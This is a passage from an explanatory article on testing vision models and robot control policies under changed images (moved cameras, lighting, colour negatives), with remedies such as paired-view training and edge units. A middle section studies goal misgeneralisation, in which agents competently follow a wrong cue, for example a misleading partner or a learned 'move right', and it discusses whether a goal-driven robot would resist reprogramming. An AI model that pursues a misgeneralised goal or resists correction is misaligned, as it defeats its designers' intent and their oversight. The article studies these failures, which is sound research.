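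IMPALA seems to depend less on the opponent. In the 2025 study, its average result only fell from 9 to 6, while the other five agents lost by 13 to 18 points in the altered game. IMPALA was weaker than most of them in the original game, so nobody could have predicted from the original scores that it would do best in the altered one.

### Robots and moved cameras

Many recent robots run on a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the soup" into movements. Researchers often test these models in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven things about these tasks, including the camera position, the lighting and the textures of the table and room. The table gives success rates for six of the ten models tested.

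| Model | Original | Camera moved | Lighting changed | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 25.3% |
| Nora | 87.9% | 4.0% | 31.0% | 50.5% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 73.0% | 67.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 92.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% | 92.5% |

The ten models average about 28% with a moved camera and 61% with changed lighting. The difference makes sense geometrically, because new lighting changes pixel values but leaves every object at the same place in the image. A robot that has learned to reach according to the cup's position in the image therefore still reaches the right spot. Moving the camera shifts that position. If a camera one metre from the cup turns by 5°, the cup appears where an object about 9 centimetres to one side would have appeared before,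 which is enough for the gripper to miss. The correct arm movement stays the same, so moving the camera is a label-preserving change as long as the objects stay in view.

The last two rows show how much a second camera helps. Fei and colleagues moved only the camera that films the whole scene. OpenVLA-OFT, which also had a wrist camera that stayed in place, succeeded in 59.7% of episodes, while the version without one succeeded in 16.8%. The test doesn't measure what would happen if someone moved the wrist camera.

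The wrist camera also helps against changes in lighting, which according to Fei and colleagues mainly affect the wider view. They checked this by replacing images with black frames. Success dropped almost to zero when both views were black, but three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes when only the wider view was black. The wrist camera can't be the whole explanation, because OpenVLA-OFT without it still reached 68.2% under changed lighting, compared with 4.4% for the original OpenVLA, which also relies on a single outside view.

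A robot can have a high success rate without understanding the scene. When Fei and colleagues added distracting objects, several models did almost as well as before, but success fell sharply when the researchers moved the target object. They conclude that the models had partly memorised where the target usually is. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often without an instruction as with one. When the researchers asked for tomato sauce instead of the usual alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero, and in the episodes they examined, the models tended to carry out the original task.

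A robot that repeats a memorised movement can easily pass a colour test. If it identifies a tin by position, recolouring the tin without moving it will not hinder the robot. Before crediting such a robot with robust vision, the tester should combine the colour change with a new position or a different target, and compare the result with performance on the same arrangement in normal colours.

### Why lighting results disagree

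The newer systems in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* did much better. Wang and colleagues tested six released systems on the LIBERO-Plus changes. Four were vision-language-action models, and the other two also used learned predictions of video. On average, the six systems succeeded in 58% of episodes with a moved camera and 95% with changed lighting. The researchers consider only three of the six evaluations close enough to the official procedure for strict comparison, but their averages are almost the same, at 60% and 95%.

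| System | Original tasks | Camera moved | Lighting changed | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 70.6% | 96.8% | 95.8% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9% | 64.4% | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 44.7% | 94.2% | 66.6% |

Both studies used the same collection of changes, so the rise from 61% to 95% under changed lighting must come mostly from the systems tested, though some of it may come from differences in how the two teams ran the models. Several models in the first study were sensitive to lighting, but none of the six in the second were.

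The size of the change also matters. *Leap-VLA* reports 53.5% success under extreme lighting, which doesn't necessarily contradict the 95% figure. "Extreme" can mean anything from a dim room to a lamp that pushes half the pixels to 255, and a drop to 53.5% is much smaller for a robot that normally succeeds 60% of the time than for one that normally succeeds 98% of the time. A write-up should give the normal success rate, the average pixel value before and after the change, and the share of pixels at 0 or 255. For a camera move, it should give the distance and angle. Testing several levels of change is better still, because it shows where performance starts to fall.

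FastWAM lost about 2 points under changed lighting but 30 with a new background, so robustness to lighting doesn't imply robustness to other changes in appearance. High lighting scores also don't predict how a robot would handle a negative. LIBERO-Plus varies the colour of the light, but a coloured lamp, like a tinted filter, can't make a black object brighter than a white one, as a negative does.

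Scores on the original tasks don't predict camera results either. The six systems' success rates on the original tasks were between 96.5% and 98.1%, so close to 100% that their ranking depends on a handful of episodes. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest of these rates but the lowest score with a moved camera, 40.2%. Wang and colleagues list its results as awaiting verification. π0.5 scored slightly higher under changed lighting than on the original tasks, but the two figures come from different sets of episodes, so this doesn't show that the lighting helped.

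*IndustrialVLA-Bench* tested each system in three complete runs with different random seeds. The results barely varied, by less than one point for π0.5 under either the camera or the lighting change. This small spread shows that repeating the same tasks gives about the same average, but it does not show how the robot would do on new tasks or how much a retrained copy of the model would differ.

### Tasks unlike the training data

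New tasks can reduce success far more than new lighting does. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboLab* that researchers usually train and test models in nearly identical LIBERO scenes. They instead took models trained only on recordings of real robots and tested them on 120 new pick-and-place tasks in a realistic simulator. The best model, a version of π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of episodes, and π0 in 5.0%.

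Such low baselines make it hard to measure the effect of a changed image. A model that succeeds in 5% of episodes can lose at most 5 percentage points when shown negatives. The tester can restrict the comparison to tasks that the robot usually completes, or give credit for partial success. Yang and colleagues give partial credit by dividing each task into steps such as grasping an object, holding it over the target and dropping it. On this scale, where 1 is full success, π0.5 averages 0.43.

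*RoboLab* also offers an alternative to testing one change at a time. The tester varies the camera, the lighting and the positions of objects together, and then looks at which settings the successful episodes have in common. By Bayes' rule,

p(θ | success) ∝ p(success | θ) p(θ)

where θ stands for the settings. If the tester drew every camera position equally often and the successful episodes are spread evenly over those positions, the camera made no difference on average. If they cluster around the usual position, moving the camera did harm. With many settings, simple counting needs too many episodes, so Yang and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the distribution. Like any such estimate, it depends on the range of settings the tester chose, and a camera that never moved more than two centimetres will look harmless.

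Success rates also don't show what happened during the task. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the robot completed its task but first dropped a milk jug beside the bin and put an orange in the bin by mistake. *RoboLab* automatically logs wrong grasps and unintended collisions, and the tester can compare these counts in a matched test too. If a changed image leaves the success rate at 95% but doubles the number of collisions, it has still made the robot's performance worse and may have made the robot dangerous near people.

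## Deciding what a failure shows

The failures have four possible explanations. The change may have removed information that the task needs. The system may have lost its competence on unfamiliar input, or it may have stayed competent but followed a different feature. If the score looks bad only next to a human score, the comparison with people may have been unfair. More than one explanation can be true, but each leads to a prediction that the tester can check.

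### What each reading predicts

An image can lack the information needed to classify it even after a colour change that software can undo. Suppose a robot sorts equal numbers of ripe tomatoes, with RGB values of (150, 60, 30), and unripe ones, (30, 150, 60), and somebody rotates the hues of a random half of the images by 120°. In those images, ripe tomatoes look green and unripe ones look blue. A tomato that looks red must be ripe and one that looks blue must be unripe, but one that looks green is equally likely to be either. If nothing else in the picture reveals the rotation, no system can average more than 75% accuracy.

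To check whether a change removed information the system needs, developers can train a fresh copy on changed and unchanged images together, with the right labels. Training on changed images alone isn't enough, because the copy would learn that green fruit is ripe. Hosseini and colleagues' digit network passed this check, so missing information can't explain why the same design failed on negatives after ordinary training. If the fresh copy also fails, information may or may not be missing, since the copy may just need more data.

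A system that has lost its competence has no usable rule for the new input, so its errors should have no pattern and it should do no better than an agent moving at random. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated 3D landscape. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Getting stuck doesn't prove that an agent has lost its competence, because an agent that steers towards wherever the target appears might drive away from it in a flipped view until it hit a wall. It would then be applying a consistent rule to a flipped image.

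The same agent also gives an example of a system that stays competent while following the wrong cue. In training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it scored far worse than a random agent.

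If a system follows another feature, its errors should be predictable. Before the test, the tester can write down the wrong answer the suspected feature would give for each image, and afterwards count how many errors match. With 43 kinds of traffic sign, a random wrong answer would match about 2% of the time. Signs that look alike raise that figure, so it helps to measure the match on blurred images too.

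*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses two checks to help interpret an agent's low score. The first measures how well the agent does on levels where the intended goal and the suspected substitute call for the same behaviour, which shows whether it is still competent. The second measures how well it pursues the substitute on levels where the two goals differ. The substitute can be hard to define, so in a game where keys open chests, the researchers counted keys instead. The levels that separated the goals had at most three chests within reach, so an agent that carried more than three keys was probably not collecting them just to open chests.

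The comparison can be called unfair because people have spent their lives seeing things at dusk, under coloured lamps and through tinted glass, and can adapt during the test, while a classifier has mostly seen photographs that somebody thought worth keeping. The 85-point gap between people and the colour traffic-sign network on negatives might therefore reflect a difference in experience rather than in how well each can see. Developers can check this by retraining the network with varied lighting and tints, but no negatives. If the gap on negatives narrows, experience explains part of it. This objection weakens only general claims about people and machines, since a network that misreads stop signs is unsafe on the road whatever the reason.

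### Does the robot have a goal?

Researchers often say that a system has the wrong goal when it competently follows a feature other than the intended one. Alexander argues in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* that his robot has no goal at all, and calls it a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". A more elaborate goal could be made to fit the robot's behaviour, such as minimising whatever its current visual system represents as blue, except holograms. He compares this to overfitting a curve, because each new test needs another exception. The robot's program already predicts everything it does and contains nothing about minimising. In one of his examples, the government department that had the robot built wanted to attack terrorists in blue uniforms, but that goal was lost when it was turned into code.

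In the discussion below the post, Alexander offers a test for a real goal. A robot that truly had the goal of killing terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, because more terrorists would then survive. The blue robot fails this test, because it lets anyone fit the lens and would leave the lens on even if it had an arm to remove it. The test is demanding, since a chess program would also fail it. The program doesn't resist being switched off, although "it is trying to win" predicts its moves very well.

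Richard Kennaway objected in the same discussion that a robot's goal doesn't disappear when somebody points to its program, just as it doesn't disappear when somebody points out that the robot is made of atoms. He argued from perceptual control theory, the psychological theory that living things act to keep their perceptions close to a set level. A thermostat on a workbench is just a switch that responds to temperature, but in a room it keeps the temperature steady. Kennaway would call that its goal, even though the thermostat isn't aware of it.

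He also described putting a candle near the thermostat. The sensor stays at the set temperature while the rest of the room gets colder, which shows that the thermostat controls the reading of its sensor, not the temperature of the room. The inverted lens does roughly the same thing to the robot. So if the robot controls anything, it is the amount of blue in its own picture. This would explain why it shoots at yellow things through the lens, since they appear blue in the picture. Kennaway himself said that the robot controls the number of blue objects, but its behaviour with the lens counts against that.

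Alexander answered that the program contains no such controlled quantity. The robot simply responds to the stimulus of blue by firing. A control system measures what remains after it acts and keeps acting until the difference is gone, but the robot fires and rolls on without checking whether the shot worked. Kennaway replied that the loop runs through the world, because where lasers destroy blue objects, firing reduces the blue that the camera sees. The dispute is partly about words, and Alexander eventually accepted that the robot has a goal in Kennaway's sense. He restated his own claim as that such goals depend on their context and that the robot can't reflect on them. A tester needs only this weaker claim, because the lens changes the context.

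Another commenter, Wei Dai, proposed a robot that models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells. It predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and it assigns a negative value to every blue cell. It behaves exactly like the original robot but, unlike the original, has something to minimise, so Alexander's argument no longer applies. Wei Dai asked what this robot wants, given that the world isn't a grid of coloured cells.

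One commenter answered that the robot wants fewer blue cells in its current model, which probably doesn't correspond to any coherent preference about the real world. Another pointed out that the robot could then just as well alter its own camera, unless its values require the grid to match reality. A third thought the question mattered only for people, who, unlike this robot, can reconsider what they want when a concept breaks down.

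Wei Dai's robot and Alexander's both shoot at yellow things when looking through the inverted lens, so a colour test can't show whether a system plans. Finding a planner inside a system also doesn't show that its goal concerns the objects in the room rather than its own picture of them.

### When "blue" stops meaning one thing

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who has also written about the blue robot, focuses on the concept rather than the robot. He uses the term *model splintering*, which he also discusses in the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). According to *Reward splintering for AI design*, most descriptive labels stand for a bundle of features that usually occur together, and a label splinters when a new setting separates them. In the robot's usual room, "blue" covers both an object's colour and a high blue value in the image, but the lens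 separates the two. If the robot had learned from rewards in that room, nothing in its experience would show which one its makers cared about.

The post proposes a measure of how badly a reward has splintered. Let r be a rule for awarding points that fits the training data. Its weight f(r) is higher the simpler the rule is and the better it fits, and m(r) is the most points the system can expect if it pursues r alone. The measure is

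Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r)

Suppose the surgical robot has energy for ten shots. One rule gives the robot a point for each blue cell it destroys, the other gives it a point for each cancer cell, and each rule has a weight of ½. If there are ten blue cancer cells within reach, the robot can get 10 points under either rule and 10 under the mixture, so the measure is 0. If there are instead ten healthy blue cells and ten undyed cancer cells, the robot can still get 10 points under either rule alone, but each shot earns only half a point under the mixture, or 5 in all, so the measure rises to 5. The designer can learn from this that the rules now conflict, but not which is right. The measure also covers only rules that somebody, or the system, has thought of.

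### What "wrong goal" adds for a trained system

Alexander's argument relies on a program that anyone can read. A trained network also just executes its weights, but nobody can tell what it will do by reading them, so calling it a behaviour-executor doesn't help us predict anything. Saying that it has a goal is useful if that helps us predict its behaviour in new scenes.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put this to the test. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, with only one object in each maze. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and ran 100 episodes per pair. For each agent, they gave every object a score and modelled the probability that the agent prefers A to B as

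σ(score(A) − score(B))

where σ converts any number into a probability. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and nothing in the training had required the agents to be consistent.

Consistency alone is still weak evidence of a goal, because an agent that headed for the object with the highest red value would be perfectly consistent. It is also risky to guess which feature an agent follows. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but the original agent with the yellow gem had seemed to prefer colour. And when Brown and Young trained an agent for one object and then for another, features of the earlier object continued to attract it, so a tester who knows only the last stage of training may suspect the wrong feature.

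Describing a failure as a "wrong goal" instead of a "wrong feature" adds nothing for a classifier, which gives one label and stops, but it adds a prediction for an agent. A commenter on Alexander's post wrote that in goal-driven behaviour, the means vary with the circumstances while the end stays roughly the same. So if a wall blocks the way to the yellow gem, an agent whose goal is the gem should find a way round.

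The distinction also affects how to fix the failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is valuable. A better model of the world usually improves performance on new input, but if the model of value is wrong, it also helps the agent pursue the wrong thing more competently. Similarly, a sharper camera would help Alexander's robot hit yellow objects more reliably.

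*Goal misgeneralisation* is the competent pursuit, in a new setting, of a goal other than the intended one. It has two precise definitions, which can classify the same failure differently. Langosco and colleagues require that the agent earn little reward and that its path be more probable for an agent pursuing some goal than for a "device", a fixed set of reactions with no goal. They calculated this in a small grid world. An agent that walked to where its goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that had memorised a single route and moved randomly elsewhere had a 0.07 probability. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in large environments, and that it is hard to decide in advance how probable each goal is.

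Shah and colleagues add that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, by which they mean that a little tuning would make it perform well. They don't require the system to represent a goal internally or to "desire" anything. Suppose a maze agent detects objects only through the green channel and walks efficiently past a red line to the yellow gem. If its designer wanted lines, Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues would count it only if a short period of extra training would get the agent to the red line, and the tester has to try this to find out.

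### When behaviour is enough

A tester can use behaviour to tell which of two goals a system has learned if the tester has thought of both and can build a scene in which they lead to different behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates goal misgeneralisation with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent mostly ran past it to the end. "Move right" and "go to the end wall" both explained this, so the researchers built a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent went through it in all 114 cases, which supports "move right".

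The network also contains a part that estimates how promising each situation is and guides the training. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, so anyone who had looked only at that part would have misidentified the agent's goal. Even saying that the agent "ignores the coin" is slightly too strong, because it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

Without such a scene, behaviour can't settle the question. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows formally that an agent trained in an environment that fits several goals may pursue the wrong one. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) mention conditions under which behavioural experiments could in principle identify a goal. The agent would have to see everything relevant, always act optimally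 for its goal and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the observer would have to be free to design those environments. People run colour tests because a system may not generalise perfectly, so these tests can't identify a goal in this strict sense.

Arghal and colleagues studied a language model that moved through grids described in text. When the grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. Errors that lean in one direction are better explained by the model following another feature than by lost competence. But some wrong moves would go that way by chance, so a tester should also count moves towards the same square when the key is removed. The researchers also recommend examining a model's internal representations, partly because failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than a different goal.

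Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any method can measure goals objectively. If a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal could be that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and each experiment rules out only some of the possibilities. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) builds on a related view, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". On this view, whether a system has goals is roughly just a question of how well that description models it. A tester can avoid much of this dispute by reporting which object the agent reached, in which scenes and how often. The claim "it wants yellow things", by contrast, would be wrong about an agent that uses only the green channel and also goes for green things.

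### Whether noticing the change would help

The side module in Alexander's robot detected the inversion, but this had no effect. Similarly, the agent that followed the bad partner didn't stop, although it had the information it needed to do so. Its input included the negative rewards it had just received, but it is unknown whether the network registered them. The tester should therefore score detection and performance separately.

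Detecting a change is enough for a robot that only has to stop and ask for help. A robot that has to correct the picture must also identify the change, since a negative and a 180° hue rotation both turn blue into yellow but need different corrections. False alarms can also make correction harmful. Suppose one image in 1,000 is a negative, and a detector catches 99% of negatives but wrongly flags 1% of normal images. Only about 9% of its alarms would be real, so a system that inverted every flagged image would spoil about ten normal images for each negative it corrected.

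### From a failure to a claim

Each claim below covers only the copy of the system, the change and the task that the tester used.

1. Compare the unchanged pixel values with a reference, and run the unchanged condition twice. If the loss is no larger than the variation between identical runs, claim only that the test found no clear effect.
2. Show the changed images to people, or train a fresh copy on changed and unchanged images together. If neither can do the task, the images may lack the information, and the failure is no evidence against the system. If either can, claim that the system fails to use information that is there.
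3. Test the suspected feature on images where it and the intended feature give different answers. If it predicts the errors, claim that the system follows that feature when the two conflict. If no feature you have tried predicts them and performance is close to random, claim that the system lost its competence under this change.
4. If the system acts, check whether it reaches the substitute efficiently from new starting points and around obstacles, and whether a little tuning would let it do the intended task. If both hold, claim goal misgeneralisation. Otherwise, keep to the claim about the feature.
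5. Claim that the system is less robust than people only if both had the same images, possible answers and time limit, and say how much practice each had with the change.

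## Making a system withstand changed input

Once a tester knows why a system fails, developers can correct the image before the model receives it, retrain the model, redesign it or let it adapt during use. Most of these repairs reduce accuracy on ordinary images, so the tester should measure accuracy on both ordinary and changed images before and after the repair.

### Correcting the image first

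Developers can correct a known fault in software if it is reversible. A program that replaces every channel value v with 255 − v would cancel a strict negative, and Alexander's robot would go back to shooting blue things.

For an unknown fault, the developer can photograph a card with patches of known colours and look for a formula that turns the recorded values back into the known ones. A common choice is

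p′ = Ap + b

where p holds the recorded red, green and blue values, A is a 3 × 3 grid of weights and b holds three constants. These are twelve unknown numbers, and each patch supplies three equations, so four well-chosen patches are enough in principle. More patches average out noise. The formula can undo a negative, a channel swap or a 120° hue rotation exactly. It can't undo a 180° rotation in HSV, which replaces v with M + m − v, because the largest and smallest channels differ from pixel to pixel. To check the fit, the developer keeps a few patches out of it and measures the error on those. Somebody has to repeat the procedure when the camera or the light changes, unless the card stays permanently in view.

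Without a card, the program has to estimate the colour of the light. One old method assumes that the average colour of any scene is grey and scales each channel to make it so. Suppose one crate contains only ripe tomatoes, at (150, 60, 30), and another only unripe ones, at (30, 150, 60). If either crate fills the picture, the method removes the tomatoes' own colour and turns them all into (80, 80, 80), ripe or not.

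Better methods learn the correction from examples. Afifi and Brown tested two small classifiers on photographs that cameras had rendered with the wrong white balance, and accuracy fell by about 6%. The classifiers did best when the researchers either corrected the white balance of all training and test images or trained on simulated white-balance errors. *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* (2021), a thesis that includes this work, adds that the random colour changes usually used in training imitate such errors poorly.

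### An alarm for unfamiliar images

When developers don't know what might go wrong, they can add an alarm for images unlike the training data. A simple version records the average and spread of each colour channel in every training image, then flags a new image if its values fall outside the range that covers 99% of the training images. This alarm would flag the negative of a night scene, which is mostly white. It would miss the negative of a scene with an average of 128, because the new average is 127. It also cannot detect mirroring, which moves pixels without changing their values. An alarm based on features inside the network can respond to more kinds of change, but may also miss some.

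An alarm that misses most faulty images can still detect a lasting fault. If it flags 1% of ordinary images and 30% of those taken through a faulty lens, a hundred images should produce about one flag without the fault and thirty with it. But the images are not independent, and a snowy day may set off the alarm for hours. The tester should therefore try the alarm on unusual but harmless days, as well as on faults that the developers did not use to set the threshold.

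The alarm must also be able to stop the robot, which the side module in Alexander's story could not do. Each false alarm then interrupts the robot's work, so the tester should report how often the robot stopped without a fault and how often it kept running despite a fault.

### Adding changed images to the training data

A network trained on negatives of every class learns to classify them, but developers can't collect images of every object under every change. In 2018, Hosseini and colleagues tested whether a network trained on negatives of some classes could recognise negatives of another. They trained it on ordinary images of all ten classes and negatives of nine, then tested it on negatives of the tenth. They repeated this for each class and averaged the results.

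The outcome depended on batch normalisation. For each filter, this technique takes the outputs over a batch of training images, subtracts their average μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then applies a learned scale γ and offset β, so an output a becomes γ(a − μ)/σ + β. The table gives accuracy on negatives, and its bottom row covers only the class whose negatives were missing from training.

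| Negatives in training | Digits, with normalisation | Digits, without | Photographs, with normalisation | Photographs, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3% | 12.2% | 38.7% | 21.4% |
| Nine classes out of ten | 97.7% | 0% | 75.8% | 15.6% |

The network evidently learned something about negatives in general when it used normalisation, but without normalisation the extra training data made its results worse. A score of 0% is far below chance, possibly because the network had learned a shortcut. Every negative in its training data belonged to one of nine classes, so a light background reliably indicated that the answer was not the tenth.

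Hosseini and colleagues suggest that normalisation helps because it keeps the inputs to each layer in a stable range. But after training, a network normally uses stored values of μ and σ, so the step is just a multiplication and an addition, which ordinary weights could also do. If so, normalisation makes training more likely to find a better rule, rather than letting the network represent one it otherwise couldn't. Normalisation is also not enough by itself, since fully connected networks scored 0% on the missing digit with or without it.

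The test was also easier than it sounds, because the researchers made the test negatives from training images. The network classified the ordinary versions of those images perfectly, so its 75.8% accuracy on negatives of photographs is still a loss of about 24 points.

In another experiment, training on negative letters helped the network recognise negative digits. The network trained on ordinary digits and on both ordinary and negative letters from A to J, and then classified 99.8% of negative digits correctly. It made no difference whether letters and digits had separate labels or an A shared its label with a 0. When the researchers trained the network on the letters first and afterwards only on ordinary digits, it still reached 95.4%. In two controls, which used negatives of random noise instead of letters or gave the negative letters wrong labels, accuracy stayed at about 30%.

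Training on a few negatives can be worse than training on none. With 10 to 100 negative letters in the training set, accuracy on negative digits fell from 28.3% to 0%, while with 10,000 it reached 99%. The network may have learned from the small sample that anything on a light background is a letter. Variety also matters, since 10,000 negative digits from eight classes helped more with the remaining classes than 10,000 from four. A developer who adds a few changed images as a precaution should therefore check that the images haven't made the system worse.

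Other research is less encouraging about transfer between classes. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (2022) examines collections in which a few classes have many images and most have few. Networks learned to ignore irrelevant changes, such as lighting, much better for the large classes than for the small ones, even when the researchers balanced the data. Results improved when the researchers trained a separate program to generate such changes and applied them to the small classes. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) studies networks that train on all rotations of some classes but only some rotations of others. It analyses a simpler mathematical equivalent of the network and concludes that ordinary networks have no built-in ability to extend what they learn about rotation to the incomplete classes. The success with letters and digits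 therefore may not carry over to rare road signs.

### Training on shifted colours

Hosseini and Poovendran trained a network on ordinary photographs and copies with randomly shifted hue and saturation. It kept 69.1% accuracy under their colour search and scored 89.9% on ordinary images, 3.7 points less than the network without this training. They warn that it had probably not learned what the objects are in any deeper sense and was likely to stay weak to other changes.

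*Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Le and Kayal, 2020) provides evidence for this warning. A network trained on images with shifted colours scored 80.5% on new images with such shifts but only 51.3% on negatives. Le and Kayal kept the saturation shifts small because large ones reach the limit of the scale and can erase or exaggerate details. The small shifts may partly explain why the colour training lowered the score on ordinary images by only half a point.

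### Unfamiliar image types in vision-language models

*Generalize LMMs to Versatile Visual Modalities via Fabricated Modality Synthesis* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses much more varied image changes to train vision-language models. Its program converts a photograph to greyscale, distorts its range of brightness, sometimes swaps light and dark, and colours the result with one of 22 colour scales used in scientific graphics. It may also add noise or blur. The researchers fine-tuned five models on about 50,000 examples, including 12,000 with ordinary photographs to preserve the models' general abilities.

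The models were then tested on thermal, depth and X-ray images, pictures of motion, and two artificial image types. Accuracy rose by an average of 8.2 points on questions about what was visible and 3.8 points on questions that required knowing what the colours or shades meant. The gain on visible content ranged from 13.6 points for LLaVA-1.5, an older model that started with low scores, to 5.3 points for the smaller of two Qwen3-VL models. A developer who uses this method on a newer model should expect a smaller gain than the average, and should also retest the model on ordinary photographs.

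### Training robots for new light and moved cameras

A robot's training can also start from images that have more to do with handling objects. In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained an image encoder, the part of a robot's model that processes images, on 32,041 hours of video of people using their hands, along with recordings of the hand movements. Their robot then learned each task from demonstrations in normal light. The table compares its average success on three tasks with that of robots using two other image encoders.

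| Image encoder | Normal light | Added lamp | Dimmer light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on hand movements | 81.3% | 51.4% | 43.1% |
| MVP | 52.1% | 5.6% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 36.1% | 22.2% | 24.3% |

The new encoder was the best of the three in every light, but it lost 30 points when a lamp cast shadows over the table and 38 points in dim light. The recent systems succeeded in about 95% of simulated episodes with changed lighting, but they were different models in a different test, so the results don't conflict. Together, the results suggest testing the real robot under different lighting.

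For moved cameras, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, trained π0.5 on pairs of images that show the same moment from two positions. Both images come with the same correct movement. The model produces a movement by starting with random numbers and correcting them step by step. If u is the right correction, and v₀ and v₁ are the corrections that the model predicts from the usual and the moved camera, training minimises the average of

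½(|v₀ − u|² + |v₁ − u|²) + 0.1 |v₁ − v₀|²

The first part pulls both predictions towards the demonstrated movement, and the second penalises any disagreement between them. The penalty adds no new target, since both predictions already have the same one. The researchers calculate that it makes disagreement count about 2.8 times as much as it otherwise would.

| Training | Success, usual camera | Success, moved camera |
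|---|---|---|
| Usual camera only | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| Pairs, no penalty | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| Pairs, with penalty | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Penalty applied to mismatched pairs | 50.8% | 25.8% |

These figures come from simulation, with the robot's wrist camera masked so that the robot couldn't rely on its unchanged view. Most of the improvement came from the paired data, and the penalty added another 7.4 points without reducing performance with the usual camera. In the last row, performance collapsed when the penalty compared images from different moments, which require different movements.

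Huang and colleagues also tested a real robot with three camera positions that were absent from training. Across three tasks, successes rose from 48 to 67 in 90 attempts when they added the penalty. In the hardest task, taking headphones off a stand, successes rose from 5 to 14 in 30 attempts. This gain of 30 percentage points has a margin of error of about 22 points, so its size is quite uncertain. The robot still failed in 16 attempts, mostly during the final alignment of the gripper. The new views sometimes hid the thin headband, and training can't recover information that is missing from the image.

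This method needs several cameras recording the same moment, which rules out most existing robot recordings. Pairing similar moments from separate recordings would be risky, given what happened with the mismatched pairs.

### Building the network around edges

Instead of hoping that a network learns to disregard a change, developers can design it so that the change makes no difference. Le and Kayal replaced the first layer of a convolutional network with units that respond to edges regardless of their direction from dark to light. At each position, a unit computes

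Σ α_c |w · (p_c − p̄_c)| + b

where p_c is a small patch of colour channel c, p̄_c is its average, w is a set of weights shared by all three channels, α_c is the importance of the channel and b is a constant. Suppose w is (−1, 1) and two neighbouring pixels have the values 0.2 and 0.9. The weighted sum is 0.7. In the negative, the pixels have the values 0.8 and 0.1 and the sum is −0.7, but the absolute value is again 0.7.

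The table gives the average accuracy of ten networks of each type on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200.

| Network | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, negative | CIFAR-10, shifted colours | Tiny ImageNet, ordinary | Tiny ImageNet, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.8% | 32.7% | 61.4% | 52.4% | 11.6% |
| Edge units | 77.5% | 76.3% | 73.2% | 44.1% | 42.5% |
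| Trained on shifted colours | 82.3% | 51.3% | 80.5% | 48.6% | 19.7% |
| Both | 81.1% | 81.1% | 80.4% | 42.3% | 41.6% |

Edge units almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on negatives, and colour training almost eliminated it on shifted colours. On CIFAR-10, combining the two let a network handle both changes and lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by only 1.7 points. On Tiny ImageNet, the same combination lowered it by 10 points, perhaps because colour helps more in telling 200 classes apart. Le and Kayal note that standard designs have had years of tuning on these datasets and networks with edge units have not, so part of the drop may be avoidable.

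The edge units discard which side of an edge is lighter, so they suit a task where that doesn't matter. But they keep more information than a greyscale image does. The pure green letter on a grey background, which vanished in greyscale after a hue rotation turned it red, would still produce strong edges in the separate channels.

Developers can get a similar effect through training alone. Kihara and colleagues used a standard edge detector to turn photographs into line drawings and trained a teacher network on the drawings. They trained a student network on the colour photographs with the teacher's guidance. The student scored 71.1% on ordinary images and, leaving out the unrotated images, an average of 65.5% over nine hue rotations. Its rotation score was about the same as that of the student with the event-camera teacher and five points better than the standard network's, so an ordinary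 edge detector is enough for this purpose. But the student was more sensitive to fine-grained noise, which lowered its score by 35.5 points, compared with 29.6 for the standard network.

Withholding colour from the teacher isn't enough by itself. Another teacher received only the differences in brightness between two altered versions of each photograph. Its student averaged 56.9% over the rotations, nearly four percentage points below the standard network.

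### Sharing what the network learns across hues

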